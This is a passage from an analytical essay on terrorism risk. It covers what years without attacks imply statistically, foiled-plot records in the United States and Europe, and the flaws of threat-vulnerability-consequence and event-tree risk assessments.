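One commenter went further and argued that the absence of attacks could be evidence for a network. Without one, angry individuals would probably have committed small acts of sabotage, while a disciplined organisation would have restrained them. This is possible, so Yudkowsky went too far in claiming that a network is always less likely to stay quiet than no network. His claim depends on an assumption about how people behave and does not follow from the arithmetic alone. But the effect would be small in the example above, where a waiting network that stopped every lone saboteur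 would raise the ratio in its favour only to 100 to 90. The argument also implies that scattered sabotage would have been reassuring. Warren partly accepted this, saying that sporadic attacks would have alerted the authorities and spoiled any larger plan. The commenter doubted that officials would have found a burning factory reassuring.

### What quiet years show about attack rates

The same method can compare two estimates of how often attacks happen. If attacks occur independently at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). The table applies this formula to frequent attacks and to catastrophic ones.

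| | Frequent attacks | Catastrophic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rate | 2 a year | 1 in 20 years |
| Lower rate | 0.1 a year | 1 in 200 years |
| Quiet period | 5 years | 25 years |
| Chance of that quiet period at the higher rate | 1 in 22,000 | 29% |
| Chance of that quiet period at the lower rate | 61% | 88% |
| Likelihood ratio for the lower rate | about 13,000 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |

Five years without an attack are enough to settle the first question for almost anybody, but 25 years without one settle very little about the second. A person who began with even odds on the second question would now be about 75 per cent confident in the lower rate. Someone who began at ten to one in favour of the higher rate would still favour it by about three to one.

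The ratio depends on how many attacks were expected but did not happen, not on the length of the wait. At 2 attacks a year, we would expect ten in five years, but at one attack every 20 years, we would expect only 1.25 in 25 years, and seeing none would be quite common. It would take about 67 years without an attack to favour the lower catastrophic rate by 20 to 1, and more than two centuries to favour it by 13,000 to 1.

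A single attack can cancel out the evidence from decades without one. An attack in any given year is ten times as likely if the rate is one every 20 years than if it is one every 200, so an attack shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of ten. It would take 51 years without an attack to shift them equally far the other way.

The starting date matters a great deal, as Alexander argued with his example of the Haiti earthquake. Starting the American count on 12 September 2001 favours the lower rate by three to one, but starting it one day earlier favours the higher rate by about three to one. The fairest of the three starting dates is 1970, because nobody chose it with the attack in mind. That record has one attack in 57 years and favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

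### The rule of three

The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a period without attacks, whereas a likelihood ratio compares two particular rates. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have never had a particular disaster in the operating theatre and might otherwise believe that it cannot happen to them.

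The rule comes from looking for a chance, p, so high that a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If each year since 2001 counts as one trial, 25 years without a catastrophic attack give an upper limit of 3/25, or 12 per cent a year. Eypasch and colleagues give this rule for more than 30 trials, and the exact figure for 25 is 11.3 per cent. At 12 per cent a year, a catastrophic attack would happen about once every eight years. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 300 years without an attack.

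Adding data from more countries has limited value. If 40 similar countries had each gone 25 years without a catastrophic attack, there would be 1,000 trials and the limit would fall to 0.3 per cent a year for each country. But the limit for an attack somewhere in the group would still be 40 times that, or 12 per cent a year. The countries would also have to be equally likely targets, but terrorists choose their targets deliberately, as al-Qaeda did when it attacked New York.

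The annual chance of an attack could be far below the upper limit of 12 per cent. Twenty-five years without an attack have a 78 per cent chance if the annual risk is 1 per cent and a 98 per cent chance if it is 0.1 per cent. Choosing a single estimate requires a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. One treats every annual chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and after 25 quiet years it gives an estimate of 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.9 per cent.

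Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that includes whatever else is known. For example, an analyst might begin with 1 per cent a year, close to the top of Clauset and Woodard's range for the whole world, and give it the weight of a century of records with one attack. After 25 years without an attack, the estimate would fall by a fifth, to 1/125 or 0.8 per cent, a much smaller difference than the choice of prior made.

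Analysts sometimes use the upper limit as the estimate, to be on the safe side. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the figure is used in a decision, and write that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For an attack that killed 3,000 people, the break-even cost of prevention is $426 million a year if the annual chance of the attack is 1 per cent, and $5.1 billion if it is 12 per cent. If the lower estimate is closer to the truth, most of the $5.1 billion could have saved more lives if spent on road safety.

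*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the error grows when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose an agency lists five kinds of catastrophic attack, none of which has happened in 25 years. The rule gives each kind a limit of 12 per cent a year, and the limit for all five together is also 12 per cent, because none of them happened in the same 25 years. Adding the five limits instead gives 60 per cent a year, but at that rate the chance of 25 years without an attack would be less than one in a million.

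### When silence is informative

A period without attacks is strong evidence of safety only if an attack would probably have happened in that time had the danger been real. A low death toll over a few years is therefore good evidence about the risk of ordinary terrorism, because such attacks are frequent when the danger is real. It is poor evidence about the risk of catastrophic attacks, which are so rare that even a real danger may well not produce one within a human lifetime.

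The absence of an event is also evidence only if someone would have noticed the event. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that not seeing planets around other stars with the naked eye is no reason to doubt that they exist. Nobody could overlook an attack that killed thousands, so the record of catastrophic attacks is complete. Preparations are much easier to miss. Warren told the committee that state and local police had instructions to leave subversion to the FBI, so the lack of known plots in California's own files was worth very little as evidence, even though the lack of burnt-out factories there was real evidence.

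The inference also assumes that conditions have stayed the same. A reader of Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) asked whether the probability is constant from one trial to the next. It is for a die, but terrorism changes over the decades, as Gill pointed out. If the danger changed fundamentally five years ago, only the last five years count, and the exact 95 per cent limit rises from 11 to 45 per cent a year. Hardly anyone would take 45 per cent seriously as an estimate, but with so short a record, the reasons for rejecting it have to come from evidence other than the attack record. The absence of attacks may also change the danger, for instance if governments relax their defences and attackers respond.

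People sometimes make the opposite mistake and conclude from a long quiet period that an attack is overdue. Warren told the committee that a "day of reckoning" was bound to come. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of one next year is the same after 25 quiet years as after one. An attack can become overdue only if something builds up in the meantime, such as money, weapons or trained recruits, so anyone who claims that one is overdue needs evidence of that build-up.

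### Theories that fit every outcome

Warren cited the absence of sabotage as evidence of a fifth column. If saboteurs had blown up a Californian aircraft factory in January 1942, he would surely have cited that as evidence too. A commenter compared this reasoning to the Salem witch trials, where a crime counted as proof of a woman's guilt and good behaviour as proof that she was pretending.

An attack and the absence of one cannot both support the same hypothesis. If each raised the hypothesis's probability, the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome was, would be higher than the prior, but it must equal the prior. A theory can be consistent with both outcomes, but consistency is much weaker than support. For example, the existence of a fifth column was consistent with both sabotage and no sabotage. If a theory and its rival give an outcome the same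 probability, observing it does not change the probability of either.

Those who think the threat is small can make the same mistake. Mueller and Stewart call 11 September an aberration, which is a reasonable judgement about one attack. That judgement would become untestable if they also called every later attack an aberration and counted every quiet year as proof that terrorists are few. An agency makes the same mistake if it credits its measures for a quiet year and then, after an attack, says that it needs more of them. Whether defences prevent attacks is a factual question, but the agency cannot answer it by treating both outcomes as support for its measures.

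The remedy is to say in advance what evidence would count against the theory. One of Yudkowsky's readers wished someone at the hearing had asked Warren what evidence would persuade him that there was no fifth column. Warren spoke of an "invisible deadline" but gave no date, so no period without sabotage, however long, could show that he was wrong.

The theory that a hidden group is waiting to carry out a catastrophic attack can be tested if it includes a date or even an average waiting time. Suppose the wait is equally likely to end at any time and lasts five years on average. The chance that it would last 25 years is e^(−5), or less than 1 per cent, so 25 years without an attack are about 150 times as likely if there is no group. If the average wait is 50 years, they are only about 1.6 times as likely, which is weak evidence against the group. But a longer average wait also means a lower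 chance of an attack in the coming year, about 2 per cent if the average is 50 years.

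## Are attacks rare because attackers are few or because defences work?

There may have been no second 11 September because there are few attackers or because the authorities stop them, and the attack record alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Foiled plots can help, because they show what some would-be attackers planned and how capable they were. Unguarded targets and countries with weaker security can also help, because they show what happens when there is less to stop an attack.

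### Five explanations

Researchers and officials usually offer some mix of five explanations for why large attacks in the West are rare. Few people may be both willing and able to carry one out. The authorities may catch or kill those people in time, or security measures may deter them. Terrorist leaders may have chosen to wait or to fight elsewhere. Or Western countries may have been lucky. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

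| Explanation | Foiled plots | Unguarded targets | Countries with weaker defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable attackers | Few, and mostly inept | Few attacks, although they would be easy | Few attacks, unless the country has attackers of its own |
| Effective counterterrorism | Many, some of them skilled and well advanced | Few attacks if police catch plotters early | More attacks, including large ones |
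| Deterrence | Few, because people give up before they start planning | More attacks, as plotters avoid guarded places | More attacks |
| Strategic choice | Few in the West | Few attacks while the group holds back | Attacks depend on the group's aims |
| Luck | Several near misses by capable plotters | Occasional attacks | No clear difference |

The two explanations overlap, because counterterrorism may be part of the reason attackers are few. Mueller argued in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006) that there were almost no terrorists in the United States. But he also wrote that foreign governments, alarmed by 11 September and by later attacks on their own soil, had rounded up thousands of suspects with American help.

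### The plots that came to light

Mueller and Stewart counted 124 plots by Islamist extremists to commit terrorism in the United States between 11 September 2001 and the end of 2017. The authorities stopped 97 of them. The plotters carried out the other 27 in some form. Ten of those attacks killed people, an average of six a year.

In *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, Mueller and Stewart (2012) went through the first 50 cases. They think most of the plotters were incapable of much, so the fact that 78 per cent of known plots were stopped may not show that defences are strong. One man hoped to topple the Sears Tower in Chicago into Lake Michigan so that the wave would free prisoners from a jail. A group in Los Angeles robbed petrol stations to pay for a gun and left a mobile phone at the last one, which led the police to them. FBI operatives took part in nearly half of the cases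 and encouraged some of the grander schemes. In ten years, no Islamist terrorist in the United States had managed to set off even a simple bomb.

Mueller and Stewart accept that a few of the 97 foiled plots might have succeeded, and estimate that without the arrests, deaths might have risen from six a year to 12 or perhaps 18. That is roughly 100 to 200 extra deaths over 16 years, or one or two for each foiled plot. The plots that went ahead killed between three and four people each on average. If the foiled plots had been equally deadly, the total would have been about 28 deaths a year, still far fewer than drown in bathtubs.

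They also point to the many people, perhaps hundreds, whom the authorities suspected of terrorist ambitions but could convict only of lesser offences. Most people jailed in terrorism-related cases served short sentences, and none had attempted an attack after release. This is useful evidence of what some suspects did once they were free, but prison or knowing that the police were watching may have changed their minds.

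Other researchers have counted differently. PJ Media's *Scholar* (2017) reports that the policy analyst David Inserra counted 97 American plots and attacks since 2001, of which the authorities foiled 82. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, which summarises a START consortium project, lists 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, and another 314 in allied countries. START covered eight more years than Mueller and Stewart but found slightly fewer American plots, so the totals depend on what counts as a plot.

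*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 plots against American targets over 25 years that had failed or that the authorities had thwarted. Dahl found that conventional law enforcement had stopped most of them, especially the domestic ones, and that imaginative intelligence analysis had contributed much less. This finding fits both explanations, because ordinary police work prevents attacks but is also most likely to catch careless plotters.

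### The 2006 airliner plot

One foiled plot could have killed more people than all the others on Mueller and Stewart's list of 50 cases. In August 2006, British police arrested a group that planned to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives hidden in drinks bottles. Prosecutors identified seven flights from London to North America as likely targets. If each had carried 200 to 300 people, 1,400 to 2,100 could have died. In 2009, a jury convicted three men of conspiring to bomb the aircraft, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on that charge.

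Mueller and Stewart write that the plot "failed miserably". The terrorism analyst Mitchell Silber attributed only two plots against the West after 11 September, including this one, to the command and control of al-Qaeda's central leadership, and Mueller and Stewart question how full that control was. The police had the group under surveillance and ended the plot before the plotters had bought tickets, so it did not collapse by itself.

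The estimate of 12 or 18 deaths a year depends heavily on how likely this one plot was to succeed. If it had a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,500 people without police intervention, the expected loss would be 150 deaths, about as many as Mueller and Stewart allow for all 97 foiled plots together. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected loss would be 750 deaths, or nearly 50 a year over the 16 years. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the deaths would have occurred outside the United States and many of the dead would not have been American. Even so, one very large plot can dominate the total, as 11 September does among completed attacks.

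### Do the authorities catch only the incompetent?

Skilled plotters are harder to catch, so a list of people the police have caught may make terrorists look less capable than they are. Knowing that a plot failed also makes its planners look foolish. Mueller and Stewart mock the airliner plotter who thought that pornographic magazines and condoms in his men's luggage would make them less suspicious, but this was not an obviously stupid way to disguise religious extremists.

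The same plan can look brilliant or foolish depending on how it ended. Schneier's *Why Is Terrorism so Hard?* (2009) quotes a series in Slate arguing that 11 September was "a stupid plan that succeeded through sheer dumb luck", because American intelligence had come so close to exposing it. A reader of Schneier's blog added that if the authorities had stopped the hijackers, people might have accused officials of persecuting immigrants for taking flying lessons.

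Mueller and Stewart reasonably argue that if clever terrorists were still at large, they should have attacked by now, because they would know that the longer they wait, the more likely the police are to find them. Mueller and Stewart's figures support this. The people behind the 27 plots that went ahead avoided capture long enough to act, but 17 of those attacks killed nobody, and the deadliest, in Orlando, killed 49. The authorities were evidently not missing a large number of highly capable attackers inside the United States.

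This reply is weaker against plots that never reached the United States. If a missile killed an organiser in Pakistan before he had recruited anyone, no list of plots would include what he might have done.

### Claims of secret successes

Officials often say they have stopped many more plots than they can reveal. Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, claimed that security measures introduced after 11 September had saved thousands of lives, and by 2009 he had raised the figure to "perhaps hundreds of thousands". Dana Priest of the Washington Post often heard such claims while reporting on the growth of American intelligence. According to a source cited by Mueller and Stewart, she said she had asked officials for examples, even in general terms, and had received none.

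Two former insiders reject the claim. Marc Sageman, who followed plots in the United States as a member of the intelligence community, said that he knew of no significant plot that the authorities had disrupted and kept secret, and that the government instead took credit for "non-plots, such as their sting operations". Glenn Carle, who was the CIA's deputy national intelligence officer for transnational threats until 2008, answered "bullshit" three times. Neither man could have known about everything, but both had access that most sceptics lack, and governments have strong reason to publicise a major success.

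Claims about surveillance are easier to check, because two such claims led to public reviews. In 2006, before those reviews, Mueller noted that an early warrantless surveillance programme had monitored thousands of people in the United States. Fewer than ten citizens or residents a year had aroused enough suspicion for the agencies to seek a warrant for their domestic communications, and the surveillance had apparently led to no indictments.

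In June 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that its surveillance programmes had helped to disrupt more than 50 plots. At a Senate hearing that October, he agreed that not all of the 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the phone records programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

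But that July the board reached a different conclusion about another NSA programme, which targeted the communications of foreigners abroad. In about 30 of the cases the board examined, this programme had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. Some surveillance did work, then, although the claim of more than 50 disrupted plots was badly inflated, at least as a defence of bulk collection.

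### The case that pressure on al-Qaeda prevented attacks

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, defended the counterterrorism campaign in *After ISIL, How Likely is Another 9/11?* (The Hill, 2018). He wrote that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, was actively planning more attacks and hoped for a nuclear one. The United States and its allies then killed or captured most of the group's leaders, and the survivors had to spend most of their time staying alive. The campaign also destroyed al-Qaeda's headquarters and training camps, which stopped thousands of people who would have planned, trained for and carried out attacks.

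Allison thinks the campaign is only part of the explanation, along with luck and something nobody yet understands. He also accepts that analysts may have overestimated the chance of another huge attack after 11 September. But he argues that the danger remains. American wars and drone strikes gave more people a motive, rifles and bomb recipes are easy to find, and the United States is full of crowded places. Most of the planning for 11 September took place in Hamburg, so losing a safe haven may not stop a determined group. He concludes that preventing attacks, especially nuclear and biological ones, is still worth the cost.

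Al-Qaeda's losses were severe. In the Slate series that Schneier quotes, the journalist Lawrence Wright estimated that the invasion of Afghanistan killed nearly 80 per cent of al-Qaeda's members there. According to Mueller and Stewart, officials who examined the documents from bin Laden's house after American forces killed him in 2011 found that his followers were mainly dodging drone strikes and complaining about a lack of money. Mueller and Stewart treat this as proof that al-Qaeda was feeble, but Allison would expect to find the same thing if the pressure on al-Qaeda was working.

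Mueller replied in 2006 that terrorists did not need Afghanistan. The group that bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 had never been there. Its members conceived and carried out the attack within six months, ten of their 13 bombs went off on schedule, and 191 people died. The bombing shows that a small local group could carry out a serious attack without al-Qaeda's camps, but not that such a group could kill thousands. The attacks of 11 September took about two years to prepare and needed trained pilots and money from abroad. A campaign against al-Qaeda's leaders can disrupt such preparations more easily than it can disrupt a small local plot.

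Allison's remark about easy means is a problem for his own argument. If anyone with a rifle can kill dozens of people in a crowd, destroying camps in Afghanistan cannot explain why so few people do. His argument is much stronger for attacks that require an organisation.

### Easy targets and other countries

Mueller's best evidence that attackers are few is that people rarely attack targets nobody could protect. He asked why terrorists were not shooting people in shopping centres, derailing trains or cutting power lines. One or two people with a gun would be enough, as a pair of snipers around Washington showed in 2002. Defences would have to be almost perfect to prevent all such attacks, and in 2006 they plainly were not. People entered the United States legally more than 300 million times each year, and another 1,000 to 4,000 crossed illegally every day.

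He added two comparisons. The United States had suffered no international terrorist attack at home in the five years before 11 September either, when it spent much less on protecting itself. Israel, by contrast, had far more extensive security and still suffered attacks. Defences alone therefore cannot explain why some countries suffer more terrorism than others. (Israel may have strong defences because it has many attackers, so the comparison does not show that defences are useless.)

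Unguarded targets get hit when enough people are willing to attack them. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher whom Mueller and Stewart cite, found that the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the 1970s, most of them bombings. The later scarcity of small attacks is hard to explain unless fewer people wanted to carry them out.

In 2006, Mueller pointed out that France and Germany had not yet suffered an al-Qaeda attack, although their Muslim communities were less well integrated than America's. But large jihadist attacks on Paris, Brussels and Nice followed in 2015 and 2016. Mueller and Stewart put the annual risk of death from terrorism between 2002 and 2016 at 1 in 9 million in Western Europe, about four times the American figure. Weaker defences might explain the difference, but so might a larger number of local extremists.

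Al-Qaeda's leaders may also have held back on purpose. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, American intelligence suspected they would not attack again until they could surpass 11 September. Mueller doubted this, since the group kept promising attacks. In 2003 its leaders threatened 11 countries, and within three years bombs had gone off in only four. A preference for local wars explains the lack of attacks more plausibly than patience does, because most jihadists were fighting governments in Muslim countries and many thought attacking the United States had been a mistake.

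### Hijackings and displacement

Airport screening provides better evidence that a defence can prevent attacks, because it began on a known date and there are records from before and after. Hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. In January 1973 the government began requiring airlines to screen every passenger. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (Landes, 1978) counts 11 hijackings in the following four years. It estimates that there would have been between 41 and 67 more if screening had not begun and hijackers had been no more likely to be caught than in 1972.

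Besides screening, another change came in February 1973, when Cuba, the favourite destination of American hijackers, agreed to prosecute them or send them back. Many of the hijackers also wanted transport or a ransom and needed an aeroplane to get it, whereas someone who wants to kill people for a political cause can look for another target.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) examined quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. After American embassies were better protected, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials outside them rose. Economists call this displacement, and it is what one would expect of an adaptive adversary, an attacker who observes defences and changes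 plan in response.

Displacement can make a defence look better than it is if analysts count only the attacks it was meant to stop. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has probably deterred terrorists from attacking military bases and aircraft, but argue that it cannot have reduced terrorism much overall, because other targets are everywhere. Their argument is fair for the number of attacks but less convincing for the number of deaths. A plotter who gives up on an airliner and stabs people in the street instead still commits an attack, but will almost certainly kill far fewer people.

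The attacks of 11 September may also have been impossible to repeat in the same form. Mueller and Stewart quote the writer Russell Seitz, who in 2004 compared the attacks to the Trojan Horse, a trick that worked so well that nobody would fall for it again. Before the attacks, crews and passengers expected hijackers to land and negotiate, but afterwards they had good reason to fight back.

### What European plot data add

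Researchers who count only completed attacks cannot tell a country with few plotters from one whose police stop most of them. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025), in *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, call the loss of plots before they become attacks "plot attrition". Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, describes nearly two decades of work on a record that includes both foiled plots and attacks. He began with a master's thesis on jihadist terrorism in Europe that covered no completed attacks. In the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots the untapped data resource*, he recalls that bombers struck trains in Madrid the month he submitted it. Until then, a count of completed attacks would have shown little danger, even though the foiled plots showed that people were trying to carry them out.

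The newest figures come from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), in which member states reported 45 terrorist attacks for 2025. Of these, 22 were completed, three failed and 20 were foiled by the authorities. Six people died. The overall proportion of foiled attacks is hard to interpret because it combines very different kinds of violence. Left-wing and anarchist groups completed 11 of their 12 attacks, but they mostly targeted buildings and vehicles and injured nobody. Jihadist attacks caused five of the six deaths, so they are a better test of whether defences work.

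| Jihadist attacks in the EU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Foiled | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| Share foiled | 64% | 75% | 63% |

European authorities stop about two-thirds of the jihadist attacks that they know about, a little less than Mueller and Stewart's figure for the United States. The numbers for individual countries are too small to use for ranking their police forces. In 2025 Austria foiled six jihadist attacks and suffered one, while Germany foiled none and suffered four. Each country also decides what to report as terrorism under its own law. Europol warns against judging the threat by attacks, arrests or deaths alone.

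Simple attacks are the hardest to stop. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in 2025, nine of them with knives or other blades. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services struggle to detect such people, especially those they have had little contact with. More ambitious plots leave more traces. In September 2025, internet searches for instructions on making explosives led Belgian authorities to two young men who were trying to make them. If that pattern is general, defences prevent a larger share of big attacks than of small ones, and the small attacks that get through are weak evidence of how well defences work against a catastrophic attack.

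### Assessments after 25 years

Experts who reviewed the record for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks agreed that the United States had avoided a second catastrophe, but they gave different reasons. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, called this "a towering achievement" in City Journal's *The Shifting Landscape of Islamist Terror Since 2001* (2026) and credited the intelligence reforms of 2004. He noted that only one deadly attack directed by a foreign terrorist organisation had succeeded in the United States since 2001, a shooting at a naval air station in Florida that killed three sailors in 2019. He cited attacks in Madrid, London, Mumbai, Paris, Sri Lanka and Moscow as examples of what the country had avoided.

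That comparison supports him on attacks that kill dozens or hundreds of people. But none of those places has suffered an attack on the scale of 11 September either, so American domestic reforms cannot fully explain why the United States has not had another. Byman's *Misunderstanding 9/11* (2026) also called the American record impressive but, like Mueller and Stewart, saw 11 September as an exception. Reason's *Could the CIA and FBI Have Stopped 9/11?* warns against crediting security measures just because the expected wave of attacks never came.

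There are far more jihadists now than in 2001. In his preface to *25 Years After 9/11* (Clarke and Broekaert, 2026), the former FBI agent Ali Soufan puts al-Qaeda's strength at about 400 armed men in 2001 and, citing American intelligence, between 15,000 and 28,000 now. A worldwide shortage of recruits therefore cannot explain why there has not been another attack like 11 September. Most of these fighters belong to groups fighting for local power in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and few of them may have the wish or the skills to attack the West. Clarke and Broekaert warn that such groups can change their aims.

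The two main explanations now make different predictions. Several contributors to Clarke and Broekaert's book fear that the United States is weakening its counterterrorism agencies as it turns to other priorities. The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan again since 2021, and Hoffman cites reports that al-Qaeda has reopened one of its old training camps there. If Allison is right that pressure on terrorists matters, skilled plots directed from abroad should become more common. If Mueller is right that capable attackers are scarce, weaker pressure should make little difference. Plots are more frequent than catastrophes, so counting them could provide an answer sooner, but agencies with fewer investigators will also find fewer plots.

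## How do analysts put a number on an attack that has never happened?

No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb or started a smallpox epidemic, so analysts estimating the likelihood of such attacks have no cases to count. Records of bombings and shootings are of little help, because much of the difficulty of a nuclear or smallpox attack lies in obtaining the weapon. Analysts usually divide the imagined attack into parts, estimate each part separately and multiply the estimates. Critics question whether anyone can estimate the parts well enough, and whether the method still works when attackers change their plans in response to defences.

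### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The simplest version has three parts, which officials call threat, vulnerability and consequence:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it does

Analysts calculate an expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it would succeed, and the number of people it would kill. Suppose a railway station has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack there would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5 deaths a year. If a theatre has the same chance of being attacked and the same possible death toll, but an attack there would have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, its expected loss is 7 deaths a year. By this formula, the theatre should get protection first.

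The formula lets an agency compare places that have little in common, such as a theatre and a port. The US Department of Homeland Security promoted it widely. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) reports that the department required grant applicants to submit charts of threat against consequence.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Suppose guards are at the station on half of all days, and an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success when they are there and a 90 per cent chance when they are not. The formula uses the average, 50 per cent. But attackers who watch the station will strike when the guards are away, so the real risk is 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 9 deaths a year. This makes the station more dangerous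 than the theatre, although the formula ranked it lower.

Strictly, the formula requires the chance of success on the days when somebody attacks, which is 90 per cent, so a careful analyst could still get the right answer. The error comes from estimating the factors separately. In practice, an engineer may inspect the building while an intelligence officer estimates the threat, and neither would necessarily arrive at 90 per cent.

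Cox also argued that an agency cannot use the scores to divide its budget well, because a high-scoring target may be so expensive to protect that the money would do more good at a less dangerous target that is cheaper to protect.

### Event trees and the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

An event tree divides an attack into steps, starting with one event and branching wherever things could turn out differently. To find the probability of a whole path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

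Engineers use event trees to study accidents in nuclear reactors. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, the plant will have no power about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can check the generator's failure rate by testing generators, and publishing that rate doesn't change it.

The Department of Homeland Security used the same method in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which ranked disease agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The tree had 16 stages, from how often a group would begin an attack to whether it would attack again. The department asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The resulting report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results,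 and models far more detailed than the data could support.

The council objected mainly to how the assessment represented terrorists. The National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, explains that the tree treated attackers' decisions as random events, like the failure of a generator. The probability that a group would choose a particular agent did not depend on how many people the agent would kill. Real attackers choose weapons and targets partly for their effects, and they can see many of the defences.

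Suppose terrorists can choose between two agents, one that would kill 10,000 people and one that would kill 9,000. Experts think each choice is equally likely, so an attack would kill 9,500 people on average. A vaccine that gives complete protection against the deadlier agent appears to cut the average to 4,500, saving 5,000 lives. But attackers who want to kill as many people as possible would have used the deadlier agent before the vaccine and would switch to the other one afterwards. The death toll would fall from 10,000 to 9,000, so the vaccine would save only 1,000 lives per attack.

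The council suggested three main ways to represent attackers better:

- **Decision trees.** The analyst replaces each random choice by the attacker with whichever option would do the most damage.
- **Attacker–defender models.** The government chooses its defences, the attackers see them and pick the most damaging attack left, and the government then limits the harm with what it has already bought. If it has stockpiled one anthrax vaccine and not another, for example, it can hand out only the first.
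- **Red teaming.** People play the terrorists and try to beat the defences. This is fairly cheap and exposes weaknesses that officials have overlooked, but it does not tell them which defence to buy.

The first two methods assume that terrorists will choose the attack that kills the most people. The council accepted that some terrorists have other aims, but pointed out that the defender would then do better than the model predicts. That is reassuring for a single decision, but across a whole budget, preparing for the deadliest choice every time could take money that would save more lives elsewhere.

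The council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it. The department replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

### Where the probabilities come from

When analysts have no data for a branch of the tree, they ask experts. In a structured process called expert elicitation, they choose specialists, train them to express uncertainty in numbers, question them about each step and combine the answers. The training matters because people who know a subject well can still be poor at judging probabilities.

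Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, explain that a good estimate requires an expert to compare the unfamiliar event with others whose frequency is known. A doctor can judge the risk of a new treatment this way because there are many records of similar treatments. Nuclear terrorism has almost no similar events, and training in probability cannot make up for that. They therefore compare it with an invasion by hostile aliens and call it a "virtual risk", meaning one to which nobody can attach a meaningful number.

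Analysts have more evidence about nuclear terrorism than the comparison with aliens suggests. Governments have recovered stolen bomb material, two known groups have tried to obtain it, and physicists understand how a bomb works. Analysts can use these facts to estimate how likely some steps in an attack are, but not what a future group will want or how well organised it will be.

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment made the experts' task harder than necessary by requiring a whole probability distribution for many steps. An expert who thought the chance was about 20 per cent also had to judge how likely it was to be 10 or 30 per cent. The council recommended asking for a single probability instead. It also called the precision of the assessment's smallpox model "illusory", because the model followed every possible route of transmission from one infected person even though its inputs were very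 uncertain.

Averaging many experts' answers hides their disagreement without resolving it. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar polled security specialists on the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29 per cent. Around the same time, published estimates of the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on a major city within a decade ranged from 1 to 50 per cent.

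### Attackers who do their own research

Even a well-informed estimate may become wrong once attackers learn about it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and attackers who obtain the list. The attackers avoid the top two because the authorities will be ready for them, and the bottom two because those are probably too difficult. They choose the third, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If the attackers are instead unsure of their own abilities and copy the experts' first choice, even a random ranking will be right.

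Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and there were no defences. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split it, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attackers can attempt only one attack and care only about whether it succeeds.

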